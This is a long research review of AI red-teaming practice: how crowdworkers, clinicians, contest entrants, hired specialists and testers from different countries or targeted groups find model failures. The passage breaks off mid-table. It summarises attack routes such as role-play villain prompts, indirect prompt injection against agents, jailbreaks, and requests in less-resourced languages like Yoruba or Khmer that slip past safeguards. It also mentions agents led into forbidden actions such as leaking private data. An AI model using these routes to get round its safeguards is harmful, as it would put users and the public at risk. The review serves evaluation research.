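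Workers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Anthropic had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the original worker and the three reviewers together it was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. If 35% of attacks count as successes, chance would produce 55% agreement, and a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to about 77%. Two raters would then disagree about nearly one attack in four.

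Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' own judgement. Those judgements influenced the list of attacks and also trained the automatic scorer that Anthropic used to measure harm and to make its models safer.

Anthropic also surveyed 115 of the workers about their backgrounds. About four in five were white, and nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. But Anthropic had collected the attacks anonymously, so it couldn't check whether workers from different groups attacked differently. Linking the answers to the attacks might not have helped much, since only three respondents were Asian, one was Hispanic, and none were under 25.

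### What the crowd did not try

Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful code from them. They thought a team with more domain experts might have tried this. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a class of attack missing from the crowd's data, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character. They found this weakness in a type of model that the crowd had attacked nearly 7,900 times.

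These gaps probably have different causes. Someone who has never programmed is unlikely to ask for a malicious program, and couldn't tell whether it would work. Asking a model to play a villain takes no technical knowledge, so the crowd probably didn't miss it for lack of credentials. The staff knew how Anthropic had trained the model to be helpful, and could follow up a hunch for as long as they liked.

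The crowd's pay also discouraged exploration. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not they found anything new. Some wrote a template for requesting insults and kept changing the words in it, which produced many attacks but little information. A chemist paid this way might have done the same.

The instructions may have mattered as much. Anthropic asked workers to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave them a short list of example topics. The most common subjects in a sample of the attacks were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. A worker who took the request literally had little reason to think of code. Ganguli and colleagues considered mentioning code in the instructions but kept them open to encourage creativity, and said they didn't know how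 to strike the right balance.

Instructions can change the results even when the attacker stays the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name harms more or less precisely. They gave every version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks were also more successful when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less successful when they explicitly defined it.

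The attacker in this experiment was a language model, so people may react differently. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when comparing experts with crowdworkers. If a company gives biologists a detailed brief and crowdworkers an open one, it can't tell how much of the difference in their findings comes from the biologists' knowledge of biology.

### Doctors and engineers at the same table

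Medicine is a good field for testing what credentials add, because some errors are obvious to anyone and others only to a clinician. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. They put at least one medical expert and one computer scientist on each team and asked the teams to write difficult but realistic requests, without tricks that would never come up in medical care.

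The teams wrote 376 prompts, which the organisers ran through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later through GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, meaning they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or revealed private information. Just over half of the inappropriate responses contained false statements. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of inappropriate responses, 25.8%, but on 81 prompts it answered acceptably and at least one later version did not. These percentages come from old models and from prompts written to cause trouble, so they don't measure how often current models respond inappropriately in ordinary use.

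Chang and colleagues observed that people with medical backgrounds contributed clinical scenarios, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants described ways of prompting that tested the models' limits. This division of labour is plausible, and *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review that includes seven studies of red teaming, credits mixed expertise with a more comprehensive search. Chang and colleagues' exercise can't confirm that mixed teams find more, because it compared the models rather than the people and had no groups of only doctors or only engineers.

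*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller workshop with a similar design. Its 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, worked in 12 groups that each included a clinical expert. In about two hours, the groups found 32 prompts that led at least one of four models to give a potentially harmful answer. The organisers collected only the failures, so an error rate cannot be calculated. When they repeated the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model where a group had first found them.

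Examples from the two exercises can be roughly sorted by the knowledge they require:

| Failure | To provoke it, a tester needs | To recognise it, a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A due date of November 30 for a woman whose last period was on September 1 | Nothing special | To know how long pregnancy lasts |
| Praise for a patient's improvement between two copies of the same X-ray | Access to an X-ray, and the idea | To know that the images are identical |
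| Real articles cited for claims that they do not support | Nothing special | Time to read the articles |
| Advice to replace the knee of a patient who probably has sciatica | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge |
| A kidney calculation with a racial adjustment that doctors now advise against | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge |

The kidney example shows that the two kinds of knowledge can be closely connected. When testers asked directly whether Black patients need the adjustment, the models were likely to warn that doctors no longer recommend it, but they were likely to give no warning when testers simply asked for the calculation. A tester would have to know about the outdated formula to think of asking for it indirectly.

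The layperson's failures in the table also matter. A false citation could mislead a doctor, and Chang and colleagues found that such errors were subtle and took a long time to check. Sometimes the authors, title, journal and year were all correct, but the article was about something else. A librarian with time to check each citation might catch more of these errors than a busy surgeon.

Seating people with different expertise together is probably a sensible way to run an exercise, because an engineer can get an answer out of a model and a doctor can see what is wrong with the answer. But it also makes it harder to learn what each person contributed.

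Organisers could separate skill at provoking failures from skill at recognising them by recording who wrote each prompt and asking that person to grade the reply before anyone else saw it. A clinical panel could then regrade every reply. Suppose that doctors report 20 failures and engineers report 10, but the panel finds 20 in each group's transcripts. The engineers would have provoked as many failures as the doctors but missed half of them when reading the replies. If the panel instead found only 10 in the engineers' transcripts, the engineers would have reported as many failures as the panel found, but their prompts would have provoked fewer than the doctors' did.

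### Judging an answer

The evidence that laypeople miss medical errors is stronger than the evidence that they can't elicit them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not reliably tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They also rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers on measures including validity and trustworthiness. People like these on a red team might elicit dangerous advice and report that the model had done well.

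Red teamers know they are looking for errors, so they might be more suspicious than these participants, but suspicion is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what a good answer contains. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians checked whether chatbots had failed to ask patients for critical information. For example, a parent might mention that a child had passed out during a sporting event, and the chatbot might not ask anything that could reveal a heart problem. Every sentence in the reply could be true, so a reader would need to know that fainting during exercise can be a sign of heart trouble to notice what was missing.

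Lay judgements can also depend on how dangerous something sounds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings for the same dangerous content differed by up to 100 points depending on how the request was worded, and argues that raters were reacting to the wording rather than the potential for harm. Ganguli and colleagues had a related worry about crowdworkers who asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs. Anthropic didn't know whether these workers could tell if a reply would work, regardless of how alarming or dull it looked.

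Clinical training is not enough for every judgement, though. Chang and colleagues found that people from different disciplines defined "appropriate" differently, so six medical students regraded the responses. Two students read each response, and a third broke ties. They judged safety and accuracy by what a clinician would recommend. This made the grading more consistent, but a kidney specialist might have noticed errors that the students missed, and an ethicist or a patient might have objected to other things. The organisers regretted having no clinical ethicists among the reviewers.

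Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and ran automatic evaluators from those papers on the same outputs. Some evaluators counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, while others counted only replies that could plausibly cause harm. The choice of evaluator could change which of two models looked safer.

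The grader's standard could also change which of two testers looks better. Suppose a skilled jailbreaker gets past the refusals in 50 conversations about chemistry, but only five of the replies contain usable information. A chemist gets past the refusals in 15, and ten of those replies do. The jailbreaker looks better if the grader counts every reply that isn't a refusal, but the chemist looks better if the grader counts only usable replies. A study that reports only a success rate may therefore reflect the grader's standard more than the testers' expertise.

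### Contests and hired attackers

Public contests produce far more attacks than workshops do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models were acting as agents, carrying out tasks such as handling email or writing code, and the participants hid malicious instructions in the material that the agents read. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

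Hired specialists appear to do better. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against the same kind of attack, used seven expert red teamers from a specialist company, who worked for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (about 13%) succeeded, or one for every 22 minutes of work.

The experts and contestants attacked different systems, and their success rates were calculated differently, so the fourfold difference does not show that the experts were four times as good. The study counted a strategy as successful if it worked against any one of several models, as text or as an image, while the contest divided successes by total attempts. Contestants may also have submitted many small variations of an idea, which would lower their success rate without making them less likely to find a weakness eventually.

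Contests also attract a mixture of people, and the rewards affect how they search. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with a prize pool of $171,800 that rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a model. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and people of different skill levels. A professional aiming for the most successful attacks and a beginner aiming for a first success would produce different results even if they had the same ability.

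To find out whether experience predicts success, researchers need to know both for the same people. Anthropic asked about experience when it recruited testers for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of a defence against universal jailbreaks. The 405 people it invited described themselves as newcomers, part-time testers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. Most had attacked language models before. But not all of them took part, so their answers don't show how experienced the actual testers were or which of them succeeded.

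Tests of an AI attacker give some indirect evidence about the effect of practice. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model had a much higher success rate than human red teamers on a set of tasks from a 2025 contest. It also beat leading language models that were only prompted to attack. Specialised training in attacking therefore seems to add something to general ability, at least for an AI. The paper warns that this result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. Success in such tests often means that an agent took a forbidden action, such as sending out private data, which people can confirm without expertise in a subject like medicine.

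No study yet seems to have directly compared subject specialists, security professionals and lay users on the same model, with equal time and instructions. The evidence that individual skill and instructions affect success is stronger than the evidence that job title does. A company recruiting people to attack agents would do better to give applicants a trial than to rely on their credentials. When the red team is testing medical advice, the company also needs clinicians to read the results.

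### The risks that a profession looks for

People with the same training may also agree too readily about what to look for. OpenAI suspected this of its GPT-4 testers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 computer scientists who build or use datasets of attacks. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and cared about success rates, variety and efficiency. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or contradictions, and measured how well a system matched existing labels.

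The study attributes these views to the interviewees' training in different branches of computer science. This may be partly right. One researcher said he disliked rewriting prompts because of his background in machine learning. But only four of the 22 described their expertise as machine learning or reinforcement learning, the field the study associates with the search view, so many others must have picked up that view elsewhere. The smaller group had only two people, so the interviews are weak evidence of what caused the difference.

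The interviews give stronger evidence about what the whole group left out. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only on single-message attacks, so however thoroughly they searched, their datasets would not include failures that develop over a long conversation, such as a model slowly coming to agree with a user's delusion. Most were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company red teams may have different habits.

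Computer security usually assumes an attacker, but in the medical exercises Balazadeh and colleagues told their groups to assume that the user was a clinician trying to help a patient. This led them to failures that need no attacker, such as a model agreeing with a doctor's mistaken suggestion or fixating on an irrelevant detail in the question. A security team that searched only for ways around the model's refusals would have no reason to record these failures, because the model was answering an acceptable request.

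The organisers chose this assumption, so the exercise doesn't show that clinicians would have made it themselves. A company could ask security professionals to play well-meaning doctors, or doctors to play criminals. If the two groups' findings then became more alike, habit would partly explain why they usually differ, and habits are easier to change than the team's membership.

### Solvers from outside the field

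The most direct evidence that experts can share a blind spot comes from contests to solve scientific problems. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offered cash prizes for solutions. The companies' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or about 30%.

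Building on Hong and Page's work, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions to contest problems and asked them to rate how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 (inside) to 7 (outside). Across 320 replies, the odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each point further from the respondent's field. Earlier familiarity with similar problems made no significant difference.

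The effect of distance is small and uncertain. The 3.3% estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the underlying result became even weaker when people who had worked in teams were excluded. Only 39 of the respondents had won. Respondents also rated their distance from the problem after the contest, so winners might have remembered a problem as more foreign to them than it was. Effort was more clearly related to success. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, and the others reported 33.

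Women who entered were also more likely to win, according to the same analysis. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this because science has often excluded women from its inner circles, so women might approach problems differently. But only seven of the women in the survey had won. Among all 993 people who submitted solutions, about 8% of the women and 6% of the men won, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

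Almost three-quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on their own or others' earlier work. This suggests how an outsider can succeed where specialists have failed, by taking a method that is ordinary in one field and applying it in another where nobody has thought of using it. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who used principles of electromagnetism to solve what a company had taken for a chemistry problem.

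The companies posted only the problems their own specialists hadn't solved on the website, which probably favoured outsiders. The study therefore doesn't show that outsiders are better in general. A red team is in a similar position once its specialists have finished testing. Another specialist of the same kind would search again where the first ones have looked, so this is when adding somebody from a neighbouring field is most likely to be worthwhile.

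Outsiders also had help that red teamers may not get. InnoCentive's staff helped each company describe its problem clearly and set criteria for a solution, and the company's own scientists judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. A physicist testing a model for chemical risks might likewise think of a question that no chemist would ask, but a chemist would still need to check whether the model's answer was dangerous.

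These outsiders were not laypeople either. About 65% of those surveyed had doctorates, and another 19% had other advanced degrees. The study gives a company some reason to add a physicist or an engineer to a team of chemists, but it isn't evidence that someone without scientific training would find chemical risks that the chemists missed.

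## What testers from different countries and languages find

Companies that want a more varied red team often recruit abroad. OpenAI, for example, drew its GPT-4o testers from 29 countries. Goyal and colleagues detected no difference between regions in what their reviewers covered in technical papers, but a tester's country seems more likely to matter for problems that depend on language, local law or local prejudice.

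### Three ways a tester's country can matter

A model may behave differently in another language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and the share of requests that led to a harmful reply rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. A tester needs to know Yoruba or have a good translator to find this gap, but doesn't need to know much about Nigeria.

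Other harms exist only in a particular place. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and India to test image generators. Some in India objected to pictures of people keeping peacocks as pets, which is illegal under the country's wildlife laws. Some in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. A tester in California would have no reason to request either picture or report it. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to draw these things, and Rastogi and colleagues leave the question open.

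Some outputs would be objectionable anywhere, but only a person with local knowledge can see why. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example. A tester asked in English for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. Singaporeans would take these for Chinese, Indian and Malay names, but a reader in London could easily miss that. The tester reported that the model had repeated racial stereotypes about vice.

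One reply is weak evidence that the model has learned this stereotype. There are only six ways to match three names with three crimes, so it could have produced the stereotypical one by chance. The tester's local knowledge was still useful, because the developer then knew which pattern to look for in repeated trials.

### Singapore's nine-country challenge

IMDA ran the challenge with Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit. In November 2024 they brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to Singapore. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They tested in English and then in a regional language: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay (for both Malaysia and Singapore), Korean, Thai or Vietnamese.

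The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages from the research programme AI Singapore. Each country's team tested three of them under code names. The organisers asked testers to write like ordinary users, not attackers, and gave more points for getting a biased reply with a single message.

Before the event, the experts voted on which biases were most concerning in their countries. Gender, geography and socio-economic status each made the top three in five of the nine countries. India's team added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was on the organisers' list. Vietnam's team chose age, mainly because people there tend to favour the old over the young, which a test for prejudice against old people would miss.

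The testers flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The table shows how many of the flagged replies they accepted.

| Type of bias | In English | In regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
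| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

The largest share of accepted examples concerned race, religion and ethnicity in English, and gender in the regional languages. In one English example, a model wrote two pitches to persuade the founders of a Japanese company to adopt a dress code, stressing competitiveness to the man and inclusiveness to the woman. In Mandarin, a model described a typical family weekend in which the father took the children hiking and the mother cooked and did the housework. In Hindi, a tester asked which state a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from, and the model answered Uttar Pradesh. In Thai and Vietnamese, testers found it fairly easy to get models to repeat or explain insulting terms for women.

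IMDA took the higher figures for regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warned that other factors could have affected the figures. I think one of the most important is who annotated the replies. The percentages are shares of flagged replies, not of all attempts, so they measure how often the annotators agreed with the testers. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. Someone in Singapore might well reject a report about a Korean stereotype that a Korean annotator would accept.

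The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The gap between English and regional languages is largest, at 33 points, for biases specific to one country, which an outsider is least likely to know. It is smallest, at 8 points, for race, religion and ethnicity, which Singapore's own team had put at the top of its list. IMDA could check this explanation by having annotators from each country rescore the English replies. The choice of annotators can't explain why testers flagged more replies in regional languages in the first place. The testers may have been more inventive in their own language, or had more practice by then.

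Even local people often disagreed with each other. Annotators who knew the language and culture rejected about a third of what testers flagged in the regional languages. Some cases were unclear, as when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner, and a tester flagged the reply for ignoring other regions. Some testers also forced a model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects the model may just have picked whichever came first.

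In December 2024, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online version, which added Tamil. They flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 (61%).

The next challenge avoided most disputes about annotation by giving testers a secret to extract. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, tried to make simulated apps leak protected data. According to the initial observations in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This comparison comes from one person and one app. If the participant tried English first, having learned what to ask for could explain some of the difference.

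### Adversarial Nibbler and its successor

Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest to find harmless-sounding requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Its proposal, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), contrasts this open approach with company red teams, which usually consist of a limited number of crowdworkers or experts. The organisers hoped people with more varied perspectives would find more varied problems.

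The contest was open to everyone, but a later paper, *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), reports that people in Africa who visited the project's website during the first round submitted no prompts. The organisers then ran a recruitment campaign in sub-Saharan Africa for the second round.

Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. Their project, PLACES, used the same interface as Nibbler, so the two can be compared. PLACES collected 26,139 prompts paired with harmful images from 524 people. The Nibbler data had 3,025 pairs from 104 people, an estimated 57% of them in North America.

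Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections, but this is weak evidence that the two groups searched differently, because even neighbours writing freely will rarely choose exactly the same words. Comparing topics is more useful. Violence, nudity and professions came up in every region, while other clusters of prompts came almost entirely from Ghana and Nigeria, or from the Indian state of Karnataka. Religion was more prominent in the Indian data, and ethnicity in the African data.

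Nibbler also had a large cluster of prompts unlike anything in PLACES, but most of it came from one prolific contributor. One person's habits can therefore look like a difference between regions, especially in a small team.

Nibbler's testers referred to something culturally specific in 74% of their prompts, compared with 58% in PLACES. But Nibbler's references were more often to art, whereas the students in PLACES asked more about food, rituals, places and social life. Their prompts exposed many errors that an outsider might not notice, such as a picture of the festival of Holi in response to a request for Diwali. When a student in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a local ethnic group), a model drew a white man operating on a sheep.

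Automatic checks would have missed many of the images that students reported. ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for sexual, violent or dangerous content, rated 55.5% of them as safe. It has no category for taboos or misrepresented festivals, but it does screen for sexual content, and it still rated 85% of the images that students had labelled sexually explicit as safe. Either the model missed a lot, or the students had a stricter idea of what is explicit.

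PLACES can't show how much of the difference came from geography. Rastogi and colleagues gave the students workshops, encouraged them to draw on their own lives and surroundings, and sent back examples of original and repetitive prompts. They also paid the universities for their work. Nibbler's volunteers had no such supervision. With the same coaching, students in Ohio might also have written about local food and customs and found failures that nobody in Kano would have thought of. If so, the results would still support recruiting in more places, but a company would also have to ask people to use what they know.

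### Tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have tried to measure differences between languages more systematically. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

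On average, human annotators found 85% of one model's replies acceptable and 74% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10% to 15% of the English rate. The amount of training text in a language didn't fully explain the gaps. On jailbreaking, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of training text, as well as in Kiswahili. On privacy, replies were acceptable less often in English than in the other languages.

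The institutes also tried using a language model as the judge, and it disagreed with the human annotators on 19% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The human judgements were also limited, since most languages had only a few annotators.

A later joint exercise tested AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the organisers again began with tasks in English, translated them into eight other languages and had native speakers check the results. Because the tasks stay the same, this is a sensible way to learn whether a model behaves differently in another language. But it is poorly suited to discovering harms that exist only in one place, since someone must already have thought of a harm to write a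 task that tests for it.

Safeguards have been weaker in some less-resourced languages, meaning those with relatively little text for training models. It is less clear how far this is true of the leading models of late 2026. Anyanwu and colleagues published their results in October 2026 but tested older models, which varied a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful replies to 13% of requests in English, 12% in Pidgin and 6% in Yoruba, so safeguards are not always weaker in less-resourced languages.

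A low rate of harmful replies can be misleading. Qwen3 32B gave harmful replies to 1% of the Yoruba requests, but native speakers judged that it had understood only 8% of them. Someone who couldn't read the replies might have reported that the model was safe. A later version that understood Yoruba better might be more dangerous.

Mixing languages within a sentence, as many people in Ghana, Nigeria and India do, can also change how a safety filter responds. Rastogi and colleagues ran mixed-language prompts and their English translations through two text filters, Perspective and ShieldGemma. Perspective flagged 5.3% of the prompts only in English and 5.0% only in the mixed version, so mixing languages made it inconsistent but hardly more lenient overall. ShieldGemma was somewhat more lenient with the mixed versions, flagging 2.1% of the prompts only in English and 1.6% only in the mixed version.

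### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

On July 27, 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme to bring more outside expertise into its testing. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, EXTRA combines gifts to 18 university labs on six continents with a network of specialists who will join red-teaming work that needs particular technical, linguistic or regional knowledge.

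Two of the labs are in the United States. Pistorius (2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington for Emily Tseng's work. Tseng leads the university's Sociotechnical Safety Lab. NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group, which studies longer-term concerns about highly capable AI. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

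Microsoft writes that its red team has seen multilingual harms and patterns of abuse that vary between regions and languages. The announcement doesn't describe any failure found by a member of the alliance, which is unsurprising for a new programme. The gifts have no conditions, so a lab can spend the money on its existing research without testing anything in its local language. Labs on six continents could be studying the same technical problem. The specialist network seems more likely to find local failures, because Microsoft can recruit people to fill a particular gap.

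### Whether somebody else could find the same failures

Translated prompts can probably reveal many differences in how a model behaves across languages, but they are much less useful for finding local harms. Anyanwu and colleagues could adapt only 172 of their 400 requests from existing English collections, and wrote the other 228 to cover Nigerian situations missing from those collections. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) makes a similar point about disinformation and builds its test prompts from real fact-checks instead. A literal translation can also produce an odd test. One Telugu prompt in the government exercise asked whether somebody living in Yokohama was another person's biological parent, and the model replied with nonsense in a mix of Telugu and English.

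A translator can help a tester read a model's replies, but may not know the place they concern. Malay and English are spoken in both Malaysia and Singapore, but a stereotype in one country may mean little in the other. Translation also wouldn't have helped with the English conversation between the three prisoners, because its meaning depended on the names.

People who have moved abroad might be a good compromise for a company that can't easily recruit in their home countries, since they usually know the home country's language and many of its prejudices. The only direct evidence I found comes from Canada's part in the government exercise, and it concerns judging replies rather than eliciting them. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts stopped working as tests, including one about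 T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had already expired in Canada.

The example shows that a company has to decide which place's law and customs apply before it asks anyone to judge a reply. It doesn't show that emigrants forget the laws of their home country, because the team chose this context deliberately. Emigrants may still be out of date on slang and politics, though probably less so if they follow the news from home. A company could check by giving the same replies to residents, recent emigrants, long-term emigrants and people reading a translation, and comparing which problems each group reports. It could then ask each group what else they would test, because people may recognise a harm they hadn't thought to look for.

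One tester is very unlikely to be enough for a country. In PLACES, a student in Karnataka, in southern India, noticed that a request for an Indian bride produced only northern weddings. A red team whose one Indian member came from Delhi might have missed this. Singapore's first challenge had about six experts per country, and IMDA acknowledges that such small groups may not represent each country's cultures and languages. India's team tested only one Indian language, Hindi. Japan's six members came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Such institutions have many people who understand AI, but probably few farmers or people who left school at 15. Ratings of harm also differ between demographic groups within a country.

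Testers from the same country could find more of its local failures if their knowledge of the country varies. Suppose that these failures fall equally into five areas, such as caste, regional politics and religious customs, and that each tester knows two areas and has a 50% chance of finding any given failure in them. One tester would find 20% of the failures on average. Six testers who each knew a random two areas would find about 74%, but six who all knew the same two would find only 39%. A company that published only its testers' nationalities would describe both teams identically.

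## Whether people targeted by a harm are better at finding it

People who want broader red teams often argue that experience of discrimination is a form of expertise. An in-group tester, one who belongs to the group a harm targets, has usually met the relevant insults and stereotypes before. This might help her elicit harmful output, recognise it, or both. So far, researchers have found little sign that in-group testers are better at eliciting it. They have somewhat better evidence that in-group testers report more of what they read, but reporting more doesn't always mean recognising more.

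### Google DeepMind's experiment

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested both abilities. In it, 225 people in the United States attacked an unnamed company's model in English, producing 8,360 dialogues. For each dialogue, a program filled in a template that told the tester which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. The tester chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

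Two people then rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". These raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

| | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
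| Hate speech dialogues rated as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype dialogues rated as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both kinds of dialogue together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

In-group attackers were not significantly more successful, but the margin of error is wide. Based on the p-values, their advantage could plausibly be from about −1 to 13 percentage points for breaking any rule, and from about −9 to 3 for breaking the assigned rule. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large advantage at breaking the assigned rule, but a moderate advantage at breaking any rule remains possible.

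It also removed one advantage that in-group testers might have had, because the instructions named the group and the rule, so nobody needed personal experience to think of testing for prejudice against Hispanic women. A success rate also doesn't show which failures people found. In-group attackers could have succeeded as often as outsiders but found different failures, in which case including them would still improve a team's coverage.

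The ratings differed, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Outsiders judged a rule broken in 30% of cases according to the paper's text, which would make the overall gap 15 points, but in 39% according to its table. The table is more believable, because outsiders' rates for the two rules separately were both 41%. Even 39% can't be the average of those rates, so there may be a smaller error too. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes, which is surprising if lived experience mainly helps people notice subtle harms.

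The gap has other possible explanations. Only 17% of the relevant dialogues had both in-group and out-group raters, so the two groups mostly read different dialogues. The task instructions also told raters that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it, and gave the example that "women are best placed to evaluate targeted harassment against women". A woman who reads this before rating a dialogue about women may look harder for offence, or feel that she ought to find some.

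The two kinds of rater also objected to different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement, and also more likely to excuse a reply because it contained a disclaimer. If these patterns are real, a panel with one rater of each kind might notice more than a panel with two in-group raters.

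Weidinger and colleagues added a step for handling disagreement. Both raters explained their ratings in writing, and if the ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations before giving their own rating. This arbitrator also came from the targeted group where that was relevant. Most arbitrators partly agreed with each side. They often pointed to an ambiguous word in the rule, such as "promotes" when the raters disagreed about whether a story about two Asian girls overcoming prejudice "promotes" discrimination. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a developer could see whether people disagreed about the reply or about what the rule meant. The experiment did not test whether the arbitrator's rating was more accurate than the first two.

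### The people or their instructions

Weidinger and colleagues also compared what red teams look for with what users complain about. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each of four sources: their own experiment, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, the 2023 public event at DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable. Software grouped the dialogues into 20 clusters by content, and reviewers named the clusters. The table shows the share of each source's dialogues in each of six clusters.

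| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
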